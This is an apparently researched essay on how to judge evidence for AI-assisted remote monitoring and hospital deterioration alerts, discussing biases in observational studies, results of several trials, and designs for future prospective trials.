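People who agree to monitoring and keep sending readings tend to be healthier, or more careful about their health, than those who don't. In several drug trials, patients who took their placebo regularly lived longer than those who skipped it, and because the pills did nothing, the difference must have come from the patients.

This could explain much of the result in *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026), a pilot study at one hospital. Software phoned 86 patients every week, asked in ordinary speech about symptoms and vital signs, and sent alerts to heart failure nurses. Another 40 patients received usual care. Over a year, the patients who were called were less likely to die or have a heart failure admission (hazard ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.96). Cardiovascular causes killed 1.2% of them, compared with 10.0%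 of those in usual care.

Those percentages represent one death and four deaths. With one fewer death in the usual-care group, the p-value would rise from 0.035 to about 0.09.

The nurses' response also seems too small to have had such a large effect. The software raised 1,962 alerts and the nurses acted on 648, usually by phoning the patient. About 51 of those actions were medication changes, or 0.6 per patient over the year. In TIM-HF2, staff initiated between four and five medication changes per patient, and the estimated reduction in deaths was about 30%. More likely, the groups differed from the start. Weekly automated calls suit people who hear well and are willing to talk to a machine, and the patients in this programme completed 92% of their calls. The researchers describe the effects on deaths and admissions as exploratory and recommend randomised trials.

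In larger studies, researchers try to remove such differences statistically. Cadence is a US company whose clinicians monitor people with chronic illnesses on behalf of their doctors. *The Impact of a Remote Patient Care Program on Health Care Costs* (Feldman, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,872 of Cadence's Medicare patients with 11,449 people outside the programme. It used propensity-score matching, which pairs people whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to enrol, and then compared how much each group changed over a year, so that a constant difference between the groups would cancel out.

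Admissions fell by 23 per 1,000 patients a year in the programme and rose by 41 per 1,000 in the comparison group. Feldman and colleagues report this difference as a 27% reduction. It equals about one fewer admission a year for every 16 patients.

Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the rise among people who were not in the programme. The method assumes that monitored patients would have had the same rise without monitoring. But a doctor is unlikely to offer a blood pressure cuff to someone who is about to enter a nursing home or hospice, and insurance claims may not show that the doctor expected this. If the comparison group included more people who were about to decline, that group's admissions would have risen faster even if monitoring had no effect. Four of the study's 11 authors work for Cadence, according to the company, and Feldman advises it.

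Medicare records have also shown the opposite. *Remote Patient Monitoring in Louisiana Medicare Beneficiaries With Diabetes or Hypertension* (Winberg, Stoecker and colleagues, 2026) compared people's use of health care before and after they started monitoring between 2016 and 2020. Use rose at first and then declined, but not by enough to cancel the rise. People may start monitoring because they are getting worse, which would make monitoring look harmful. Monitoring also adds appointments. An analysis described in I.M. Matters found that monitored patients had more outpatient visits, probably because clinics schedule regular follow-up so they can bill each month. Those patients also had lower mortality, but the researchers warned that better access to health care might explain it.

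Selection also affects comparisons within a programme. The Michigan programme discharged patients once their readings had been stable for four or five days, so those who recovered quickly left early. Patients monitored for a shorter time had a larger fall in admissions, and Margosian and colleagues suggest that 30 to 60 days is probably ideal. They also suggest that longer monitoring selects patients with more complex problems. That selection could explain the difference in admissions, so the comparison does not show that limiting monitoring to 60 days would benefit patients who recover slowly.

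### Surviving long enough to join

Patients have to be alive to enrol. If an analysis counts the time before enrolment as monitored time, it credits the programme with survival that happened before the programme began. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

Suppose 2,000 people leave hospital on the same day, and a programme plans to enrol half of them a month later. During that month 60 people die, 30 from each half. The 30 who were due to enrol never do, so an analyst working from the records puts them in the unmonitored group. The analyst then finds no deaths in the first month after discharge among the 970 monitored patients, and 60 among the 1,030 others. The programme appears to have prevented deaths during that month, even though monitoring had not yet started.

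COVID Watch had a mild form of this problem because it counted deaths from the day of the test. The Michigan study had a more extreme form because it excluded everyone who died within six months, so all the patients it analysed had survived that long. A matched study such as Cadence's has to choose a start date for people who never enrolled, and the comparison is fair only if those people were also alive, at home and eligible on that date.

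### Sensors, nurses and drugs together

A programme may reduce admissions for reasons that have little to do with its alerts, such as changes in medication. Cadence (2025) presented a separate analysis of heart failure patients at a conference, reporting that 1,786 people in its programme had 18% fewer admissions than 3,401 matched people. The company also reported that, among patients whose hearts pump weakly, the share taking all four recommended types of drug rose from 9.8% to 26.9%.

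Randomised trials have shown that those drugs reduce heart failure admissions. The drugs might account for the whole 18%. If so, a regular medication review like the one in AIM-POWER could do as much without any alerts. This matters little to a clinic buying the whole service, but a clinic that buys only the triage software can't expect the same result.

A study of lung disease in Utah combined even more elements. *AI technology a game changer for treatment of COPD and asthma* (Intermountain Health, 2026) reports that hospitalisations fell by 50%, emergency visits by 20% and costs by 57% among about 1,200 patients. The patients used a home breathing test, and some also had an oxygen sensor, a fitness tracker or an inhaler attachment that recorded each dose. Software from CareCentra coached them on using their inhalers and warned them about conditions such as poor air quality. When it predicted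 that an exacerbation was close, it alerted a respiratory therapist, who coordinated care with the rest of the clinical team.

Intermountain paid the news site KSL to carry that story after Intermountain researchers presented the results at a conference in May. Intermountain has a commercial agreement with CareCentra (PR Newswire, 2024), and Deseret News (2026) reports that researchers from both organisations created the app. If the 50% figure comes from comparing patients with their own earlier records, regression to the mean could explain much of it.

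Many patients also seem not to have taken part for the full two years. The devices and questionnaires produced 11.5 million data points, an average of 24 per patient per day, which works out to about 400 days of data per patient. Some patients presumably joined late and others stopped early, and a fair analysis would have to include those who stopped.

*Interim Report from the Pragmatic Assessment of the NuvoAir Clinical Service* (2025) compared 190 participants in a home service for COPD with 570 matched patients. The participants had 31% fewer admissions over six months, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

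### Judging a programme against other studies

The HeartLogic France cohort had no comparison group, so readers can judge its results only against other studies. *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* describes how ten French hospitals enrolled 310 people and followed 309 of them for a year after implanting a defibrillator with the HeartLogic index. When the index reached 16, clinicians contacted the patient and, unless the alert was obviously false, were supposed to increase the diuretic dose by 50% to 100% for three to five days.

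Nineteen patients, or about 6%, had an unplanned heart failure admission, compared with the 10% the researchers had expected. They suggest that prompt responses to alerts may have helped, but also point out that many patients were taking the newest drugs and that patients could join the study without having had a heart failure admission in the past year. Three quarters of the patients had mild symptoms or none. Before 14 of the 24 admissions, clinicians had already changed the patient's medication in response to an alert. The study can't show how many other admissions such changes prevented.

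The rate in France was 6.4 admissions per 100 patients a year, compared with 26 in MANAGE-HF, where clinicians also received HeartLogic alerts. If the American patients had been used as controls for the French ones, HeartLogic would have appeared to reduce admissions by 75%, although both groups had it. Differences in the patients, their treatment and how each study counted admissions can evidently change the rate far more than most programmes could.

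### What these evaluations do well

Non-randomised studies can be very large, which may help them detect rare harms. If a programme seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, about six of the 5,872 people in the Cadence analysis would be affected, and a pattern such as admissions for dehydration might show up in insurance claims. At the same rate, there would be only a 30% chance that even one of the 357 patients in ALLEVIATE-HF's intervention group would be harmed.

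Smaller cohorts provide weaker evidence of safety. The French clinicians changed treatment after about 160 alerts and saw no disturbances of potassium or sodium, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

Evaluations of programmes in use also measure the work involved, which is hard to predict from a trial with extra staff. Nurses in the conversational pilot spent 2.4 minutes per patient per week, so 1,000 patients would need about 40 hours a week, or one full-time nurse. A clinic cited by the French researchers spent 257 hours in a year managing 212 patients with HeartLogic. In Michigan, patients took their daily measurements 59% of the time at first, and 75% after nurses began contacting those who had stopped.

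These studies can also be quicker than trials, because the records often already exist. The ALLEVIATE-HF trial ran for nearly five years, and a clinic's software may change several times in that period.

### Imitating a randomised trial

Some of the biases come from avoidable choices about whom to include and when to start counting. In trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then follow it as closely as they can with existing records. If they publish the protocol before looking at the outcomes, they can't pick the definitions that give the best result. An emulation for a programme like Michigan's might look like this:

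| | Randomised trial | Emulation from records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | High-risk adults at home a week after discharge | The same, whether or not they enrolled |
| Groups | Monitoring or usual care, by chance | Enrolled by day seven, or not |
| Start of follow-up | Day seven | Day seven |
| Outcomes | Deaths and all admissions in six months | The same, from every hospital |
| Analysis | Everyone stays in their assigned group | Everyone stays in their first group |

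Both groups have just been in hospital, so regression to the mean should affect them similarly. Everyone is alive when follow-up begins, which removes immortal time. Patients who later die or stop sending readings stay in the analysis. Comparison patients who enrol after day seven stay in the comparison group, as they would in a trial. The researchers would then adjust for recorded differences such as age, diagnoses and earlier admissions.

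These evaluations could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as whether a patient has a relative who helps at home. Suppose patients with such help have a 10% chance of readmission and those without it have a 20% chance. If 70% of enrolled patients have help but only 40% of the others do, then 13% of enrolled patients and 16% of the others would be readmitted even if monitoring had no effect. That difference would look like a 19% reduction in readmissions, about the size of Cadence's heart failure result.

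Researchers can look for such differences by checking an outcome that monitoring should not affect. If monitored heart failure patients also die less often of cancer, for example, they were probably healthier to begin with. Similar cancer death rates would be some reassurance, but the groups could still differ in ways that affect only the heart. Emulation also can't separate the effect of alerts from the effects of the nursing and drugs that come with them, unless some patients had the same care without the alerts.

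### Sentinel and historical controls

Kim and colleagues plan to compare admissions and deaths between patients monitored with Sentinel and controls from an earlier period. The study would include Sentinel patients both with and without the agent's clinical recommendations.

The choice of controls will decide what the study measures. If the controls are earlier AnsibleHealth patients who had the same devices and nurses, the difference in outcomes will be closer to the effect of the agent. If they had no monitoring, the study will test the whole service, and a good result would be weak evidence about Sentinel's triage.

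Even with well-chosen controls, the programme and the patients may change between the two periods. Michigan's nurses raised the share of daily measurements from 59% to 75% within about a year. If AnsibleHealth made a similar improvement around the time it introduced Sentinel, any resulting benefit would appear to come from the agent. New drugs or healthier recruits could have the same effect. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 patients, accurate alerts reduced admissions by 6%. Ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide an effect of that size or be mistaken for one.

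Some changes could make Sentinel look worse. AnsibleHealth gets much of its data from exchanges that pool records from many hospitals. If more hospitals join, the company will learn of admissions it would have missed in the earlier period.

The choice of start date could also bias the comparison. Patients who have already been in the programme for a year when Sentinel is introduced have survived the risky weeks after joining. Comparing them with earlier patients who are followed from their first day would favour Sentinel even if it made no difference. A published protocol could prevent this by requiring that both groups be followed from the day they joined. It could also require the same entry criteria and source of admissions data for both.

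Every control patient belongs to the earlier period and every Sentinel patient to the later one, so no protocol can remove the effect of other differences between the periods. Comparing the two Sentinel groups with each other might avoid this problem if AnsibleHealth ran them at the same time. That comparison would then be more informative than comparing either group with the earlier patients, especially if patients were randomly assigned to whether their clinicians saw the recommendations.

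## What AI alerts have achieved inside hospitals

Patients on a hospital ward are close to nurses, doctors and an intensive care unit, so an alert is more likely to help them than it would at home. Two large randomised trials found fewer deaths when staff received AI alerts, and so did a before-and-after study of 11 hospitals. Other hospital alerts have made no difference, including one that was good at identifying patients at risk of dying.

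### Warnings from an electrocardiogram

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, ran a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software used an electrocardiogram to estimate each patient's risk of death. Physicians in the intervention group received the software's report, plus a warning if the patient's score was in the top 5% for the wider population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients scored that high, because people in hospital are sicker than average.

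Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The reduction came mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. Physicians received warnings only about these high-risk patients, so any effect of the warnings should appear among them.

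The size of the effect is harder to accept. If the whole benefit came from the tenth of patients with high scores, their mortality must have fallen by about seven percentage points, or one death prevented for every 14 patients. In this group, 0.2% died of cardiac causes with the alerts and 2.4% without them, a 93% reduction. If each arm had about 800 high-risk patients, that is one or two deaths compared with 19, and chance has probably exaggerated the difference. The difference in cardiac deaths also accounts for only about two of the seven points, so most of the prevented deaths would have to be from other causes, such as sepsis. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced mortality. Most of them could profit if the software is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

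A 2025 trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested software that checks hospital patients for a weakly pumping heart. Mortality was 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound, the scan that would confirm the problem, for 17.1% of patients with the software and 17.3% without it. Since the software did not lead to more scans, its failure to reduce deaths is unsurprising.

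### CONCERN: sharing a nurse's worry

Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change much. A system called CONCERN uses machine learning to detect this pattern. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see beside the patient's name. The icon can alert doctors to a nurse's worry when they have not noticed the problem themselves.

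*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in four US hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to display the system's icon and 37 to continue without it. Both groups had the same hospital rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. The researchers analyzed 60,893 hospital stays.

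Patients died in 0.55% of stays with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one fewer death for every 250 patients. But the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine, so the raw figures probably overstate the benefit. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for time in intensive care and found a hazard ratio of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78). Applied to the usual-care death rate, that is about one fewer death for every 300 patients, which would still be a very good result for a system that displays its assessment as a coloured icon.

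The way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated the benefit. They counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. These transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN after adjustment, so some deaths may have been missed. Before adjustment, transfers rose from 1.35% to 1.53% of stays. That rise is less than half as large as the fall in deaths, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

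Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any such event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, whose death would then not be counted in the CONCERN group. Comparing all deaths in hospital, whatever came before them, would show how much these choices matter.

If the extra transfers helped save lives, a hospital needs enough intensive care beds to get the same result. On the website JournalFeed, Liu praises the system but recommends adding intensive care capacity before introducing a similar one.

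### Alerts that call a rapid response team

Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care staff who go to ward patients whose condition is getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, connected its teams to the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into Epic's health records. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and messages the team's phones when a score passes 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The health system chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

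In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, or one fewer death for every 22 high-risk patients. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 18% lower. From a starting rate of 23.1%, that is a fall of about 3.3 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

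The share of high-risk stays in which someone called the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. If the additional calls produced the whole adjusted benefit, more than one in four would have had to prevent a death, which seems far too many. The team may also have reached other patients sooner. But the hospitals trained their staff at the same time, and a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training or other changes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the health system was still moving its hospitals to Epic's records system in 2024, so some may also have been adapting to new software.

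The high-risk group may also have come to include more patients who were never in much danger. If staff who know about the score measure vital signs more often, they will catch more brief disturbances, and more of these patients will get a score above 60. The death rate in the group would then fall even if no one lived longer. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credits the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm.

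Taj and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues with a better comparison group. Nineteen US hospitals introduced a deterioration score at different times, so the researchers could compare hospitals using it with those still waiting for it. Among 43,949 stays with an alert, mortality within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was in use (relative risk 0.84, 0.78 to 0.90), or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The hospitals were not randomised. Nurses reviewed the scores remotely, which makes this the hospital programme most like home monitoring, although its patients were already in hospital.

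Older randomised trials found no such benefit. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one, so the software clearly identified patients at higher risk. But telling a nurse about the alerts reduced neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* sent alerts to a rapid response team for some patients and hid them for others. Among its 571 patients, 17.8% of those with active alerts and 18.2% of those with hidden alerts were transferred to intensive care. That trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on survival, and the CONCERN results suggest that fewer transfers may be the wrong goal.

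### Sorting patients by whether anyone responded

A study of cardiac arrests on hospital wards reported a larger relative benefit than any of these, but its design could have produced much of the difference. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,627 admissions to a South Korean hospital during 2023. Software calculated the risk of cardiac arrest from blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and raised an alert in 2,906 admissions. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

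Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of those admissions. Park and colleagues called these the AI-guided group and the other 1,497 the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 15 of the AI-guided admissions (1.06%) and 31 of the usual care admissions (2.07%). Deaths in hospital were also less common in the AI-guided group (1.70% compared with 2.74%).

The study compared patients whose alerts led to a response with patients whose alerts did not. All of them had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without the software. It is also an unreliable measure of the value of responding, because the patients who received no response differed in other ways.

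The patients who received no response were two years older on average and had more abnormal vital signs at admission. Many arrived when the rapid response team was off duty, as it worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm. A patient who deteriorates at night, when few staff are around, may be more likely to have a cardiac arrest with or without an alert. Park and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week on which patients were admitted, but not for the hour of the alert, and they had no data on patients' other illnesses. However, the patients who received a response were slightly sicker on a standard warning score at the time of the alert, which could have hidden part of a real benefit.

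Timing also creates a form of the immortal time bias described earlier. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has responded, would normally be counted in the group without a response.

This could explain the whole result. Suppose that responding did no good and that 15 of the 46 arrests came before staff could act. All 15 would be counted in the usual-care group. The other 31 would split almost evenly, with about 15 in the AI-guided group and 16 in the usual-care group, because the groups were similar in size. The totals would be 15 and 31, as in the study. Nobody has reported how many arrests came that early.

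The survival curves have the same problem, because they measure time from the response in the AI-guided group and from the alert in the others. Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when the response came after 20 to 24 hours as when it came within four. Prompt treatment may well save lives, but slow responses may also be more common at night and at weekends, which could explain some of the difference. A randomised trial of the software is now under way at several hospitals.

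Taj and colleagues describe a similar comparison in a well-known sepsis study, where patients whose clinicians confirmed an alert did better than those whose clinicians did not. Evaluations of home monitoring could easily make the same mistake, because their records show which alerts led to a phone call. Patients who answer the phone are likely to be at home, awake and well enough to talk.

### What carries over to patients at home

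The randomised trials provide good evidence that clinicians can save lives by acting on a computed risk. The failed trials matter just as much to home programmes, because they show that an accurate alert can reach a professional and still change nothing. The conditions for responding, however, are very different:

| | On a hospital ward | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Scores updated every 15 minutes or every hour | Usually one set of readings a day, with gaps |
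| First response | Staff on site | A call after 24 minutes in COVID Watch and 1.4 days in CHROMED |
| Examination | At the bedside | By phone or video, unless someone travels |
| Treatment | Intravenous drugs, oxygen, intensive care | Mostly tablets and advice, or a trip to hospital |

Two factors in the formula for admissions prevented, the share of patients treated in time and the share helped by treatment, are therefore likely to be lower at home than in hospital. TIM-HF2 had physicians available around the clock, which shortened the wait, but they could not listen to a patient's lungs or start a drip. A doctor on a ward who is unsure whether a patient is in danger can examine them and come back an hour later, while a nurse on the phone often has to choose between waiting and sending the patient to an emergency department.

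Some of CONCERN's inputs are also unavailable at home, because they depend on nurses seeing the patient many times a day. Rossetti and colleagues note that such care would not be feasible outside a hospital. A home system could look for a similar pattern in patients' behaviour, such as extra weighings or calls to the clinic, but the trial provides no evidence that this would work.

Alerts have some advantages in home monitoring. Staff already observe ward patients and may notice many problems without software, whereas an alert may be the first sign anyone gets of a problem at home. A response the next morning can also be early enough for heart failure, but it may be too late for a ward patient at risk of cardiac arrest.

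More patients went to intensive care in the CONCERN trial, which may partly explain why fewer died. The equivalent step for someone at home is hospital admission, which most home programmes try to prevent. A home programme that saved lives in the same way could therefore seem to have failed because it increased admissions.

The size of the benefit in hospitals cannot be assumed to apply at home, because it depends on the patients' risk of dying. Before the alerts began, nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas died in hospital. In TIM-HF2, about 11 of every 100 patients in usual care died in a year, or roughly 0.2% a week. Even if home alerts reduced deaths by 17%, as the electrocardiogram warnings did, they would prevent about one death for every 2,700 such patients monitored for a week. The hospital studies suggest that home alerts could help, but measuring how much would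 require a trial in people's homes.

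## Which comparisons a prospective trial should make

A trial can measure the effect only of whatever differs between its arms. Suppose that 178 of every 1,000 patients in a home monitoring programme enter hospital in a year when AI triages their readings. With these invented figures, the same programme looks very good or slightly harmful depending on the control arm:

| Control arm | Admissions per 1,000 | Result with AI triage | Question answered |
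|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care, no monitoring | 200 | 11% fewer | Does the whole programme help? |
| Same sensors, alerts withheld | 190 | 6% fewer | Do alerts help at all? |
| Same sensors, threshold rules | 180 | 1% fewer | Does AI triage beat threshold rules? |
| Same sensors, staff review everything | 170 | 5% more | Can AI safely replace human review? |

All four results could be true at once. The software's seller would probably advertise the 11%, but a clinic that already uses threshold rules to monitor its patients would gain only the 1%.

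### Rules, withheld alerts and usual care

To find out whether AI triage beats threshold rules, researchers should give both arms the same sensors, responders and treatments, and randomise only the software that sorts the readings. None of the home monitoring trials described earlier did this.

A trial comparing AI triage with rule-based alerts needs well-chosen rules. In the Sentinel study, the fixed thresholds flagged 250 of 467 readings and the AI agent flagged 144. If nurses had time for only 150 calls, a trial of those two systems would partly test how nurses cope with 100 more alerts than they can handle. Researchers could adjust the cutoffs until both systems send the same number of alerts. Any difference in outcomes would then come from which patients the alerts concern and when they arrive. If the main reason to use the AI is to save work, researchers could instead let each system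 send its usual number of alerts and give both arms the same staff.

A control group whose alerts are withheld, as in LINK-HF2 and ALLEVIATE-HF, shows whether alerts help. This design works best with sensors whose output patients cannot see. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale sees the number and may phone the clinic without an alert, so the trial measures only what the software adds to the patient's own judgement. Masking is also difficult, because a nurse who phones a patient about an alert reveals that patient's group, even though the LINK-HF2 record on Syfrah lists patients, clinicians and assessors as masked.

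An insurer deciding whether to pay for a whole programme needs a comparison with usual care. The result depends on how good that care is, so researchers should record what the control patients received. In ACCOMPLISH, usual care was supposed to include a phone call in the first week. Yende and colleagues report that staff called 64% of the usual-care patients and 78% of those called answered.

### Replacing human review

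A clinic that wants AI to take over some of its staff's reviewing needs evidence that patients will not do much worse, though they need not do better. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference is poor evidence of this, because a small trial will often miss a difference even if the new system is considerably worse.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new system passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two systems lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, applies this test to drugs.

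MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, used the same approach for AI triage. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and also helped radiologists detect cancers. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one.

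There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper end of the interval was just within the researchers' preset margin of a 20% increase. An increase of that size would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

For heart failure, researchers could derive a non-inferiority margin from TIM-HF2, in which staff reviewed every monitored patient's data. The hazard ratio for death was 0.70, so the death rate was about 1.43 times as high in usual care as with monitoring. Researchers commonly require a new system to keep at least half of the proven benefit. Because hazard ratios multiply, losing half of the benefit corresponds to a hazard ratio equal to the square root of 1.43, or about 1.20. AI triage would meet this requirement if the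 confidence interval for its hazard ratio for death, compared with full human review, stayed below 1.20.

However, at TIM-HF2's death rate of 7.9 per 100 patients a year, that margin would allow up to 1.6 more deaths per 100 patients a year, a risk many patients would refuse. The benefit of monitoring may also be smaller than estimated. The upper limit of the confidence interval in TIM-HF2 was 0.96, and preserving half of that smaller benefit would require a margin of about 1.02, which is too strict for any feasible trial. EMA asks researchers to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and accepts that no rule covers every case. A team that cannot justify a margin it could test should keep human review and use AI only to set the order of review.

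Poor conduct makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If staff ignore alerts in both arms, or patients stop sending readings, the outcomes will be similar whichever system sorts the data. In plans for new guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the EMA warns that a trial's design and conduct can make it insensitive to real differences.

The same thing happens when monitoring does not work. In a programme like ACCOMPLISH, a system that picked patients at random might well prove non-inferior to nurses. This kind of trial therefore makes sense only where an earlier trial has shown that human review helps. If ethical, a third arm without alerts can check that human review still helps.

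### Silent running and a small supervised study

Before a trial, researchers can run the software on live data without showing anyone the output. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call this a silent trial and recommend it for choosing cutoffs and testing whether the software fits a clinic's systems.

Running a model silently, without affecting care, can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. Google's software for reading mammograms ran silently on 9,266 cases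 at 12 British sites. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the live data differed enough from the earlier data that the software needed a new cutoff.

A home triage agent could also fail in live use because records arrive late. A hospital may date a discharge summary Monday, but the monitoring company may not receive it until Wednesday. A retrospective study that selects records by date would give the agent the summary on Monday, but in live use the agent would not have it until Wednesday. Silent running would reveal such delays. It would also show how many alerts staff should expect each day, and how many would come before the patient's first call to the clinic.

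*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the software's answers against what clinicians found on site. The review also found no formal guidelines for silent trials. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board in the United States must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device, even though nobody acts on its output.

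The next step is a small study in which staff use the output under supervision. For example, six nurses might use the agent for two months with 100 patients, while a physician checks every reading it rates low priority. The researchers would record how long the nurses take, how often they overrule the agent, and whether they notice its errors.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, provide DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for such studies. Staff are counted as participants along with the patients, because an experienced nurse may get more out of the same software than a new one. A comparison group is optional, since these early studies are too small to measure benefit. Researchers may also improve the software during an early study, but doing so during a full trial would make its results very hard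 to interpret. Vasey and colleagues note that users' trust changes with experience, so the full trial should probably start only once the nurses are used to the system.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

Randomising individual patients usually gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but the same nurses may look after both arms. If the agent keeps pointing out that a patient left hospital the day before, the nurses may start to check for recent discharges in the control arm too. If AI triage would reduce admissions from 20% to 15%, but control patients get half the benefit through what the nurses have learned, the trial will compare 17.5% with 15% and find half the true effect.

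Researchers can avoid this by randomising clinicians, as in the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, or whole units, as in CONCERN. They then need more patients, because people treated in the same place tend to resemble each other. Researchers can also give each arm its own response team, as in ACCOMPLISH, where the teams themselves were being tested. But each team there had only four nurses, so the results of one exceptionally good nurse could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

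If a health system intends to introduce the software everywhere, a stepped-wedge trial may be more acceptable. All clinics start without the software and switch to it in random order, perhaps one every two months, so each provides data from before and after. Because more clinics use the software as time passes, its effect can be confused with other changes over time. If admissions fall every spring and most clinics switch in spring, the software will look effective unless the analysis separates the two effects. Researchers can separate them because clinics switch at different times, but only if they model the trend correctly. The random order also matters, because introducing software in stages does not by itself make a trial. Stanford's hospital, for example, introduced a deterioration alert in four units one after another.

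A factorial trial tests two changes at once. ACCOMPLISH did this with its questionnaires and response teams, and compared each option across both versions of the other. A similar trial of AI could combine two kinds of triage with two kinds of response. These invented admission rates show what it might find:

| | Next-day call | Same-day call with power to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | 20% | 18% |
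| AI triage | 20% | 14% |

A trial could test AI triage with both a fast and a slow response to alerts. If triage lowered admissions by four percentage points with the fast response and not at all with the slow one, the average reduction would be two points. This design could distinguish a failure of the alerts from a failure of the response, which ALLEVIATE-HF could not do. It would need many more patients to show reliably that the benefit depends on the response than to estimate the average effect.

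### What a cutoff can reveal

A clinic with a working alert system could randomise patients to different alert cutoffs to learn whether it should alert staff about more patients or fewer. For example, half the patients could trigger an alert at a predicted risk of 10%, and the other half only at 20%. The analysis should include everyone whose score reaches 10% and follow them from that day. Both arms receive the same care until then, so the patients who reach 10% are comparable between arms.

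If 300 patients in each arm reach a predicted risk of 10%, and 45 are admitted with the lower cutoff and 54 with the higher one, the lower cutoff prevents nine admissions. If it also produces 600 more alerts that take 15 minutes each, preventing each admission takes about 17 hours of staff time. The clinic can then decide whether staff would do more good by spending those hours elsewhere. A trial that compared alerts with no alerts would measure only the average benefit, which might come almost entirely from patients at much higher risk.

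Researchers can sometimes use regression discontinuity to estimate an alert's benefit at the cutoff without randomising anyone. If the cutoff is 65, a patient who scores 64 and one who scores 66 are probably much alike, but only one of them triggers an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at 65 is therefore likely to be an effect of the alert.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a regression discontinuity design to study the Stanford alert, which was based on the Epic Deterioration Index. A score of 65 prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers took 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65 and fitted one line to outcomes below the cutoff and another to outcomes above it. At the cutoff, the share of patients who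 had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest dropped by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

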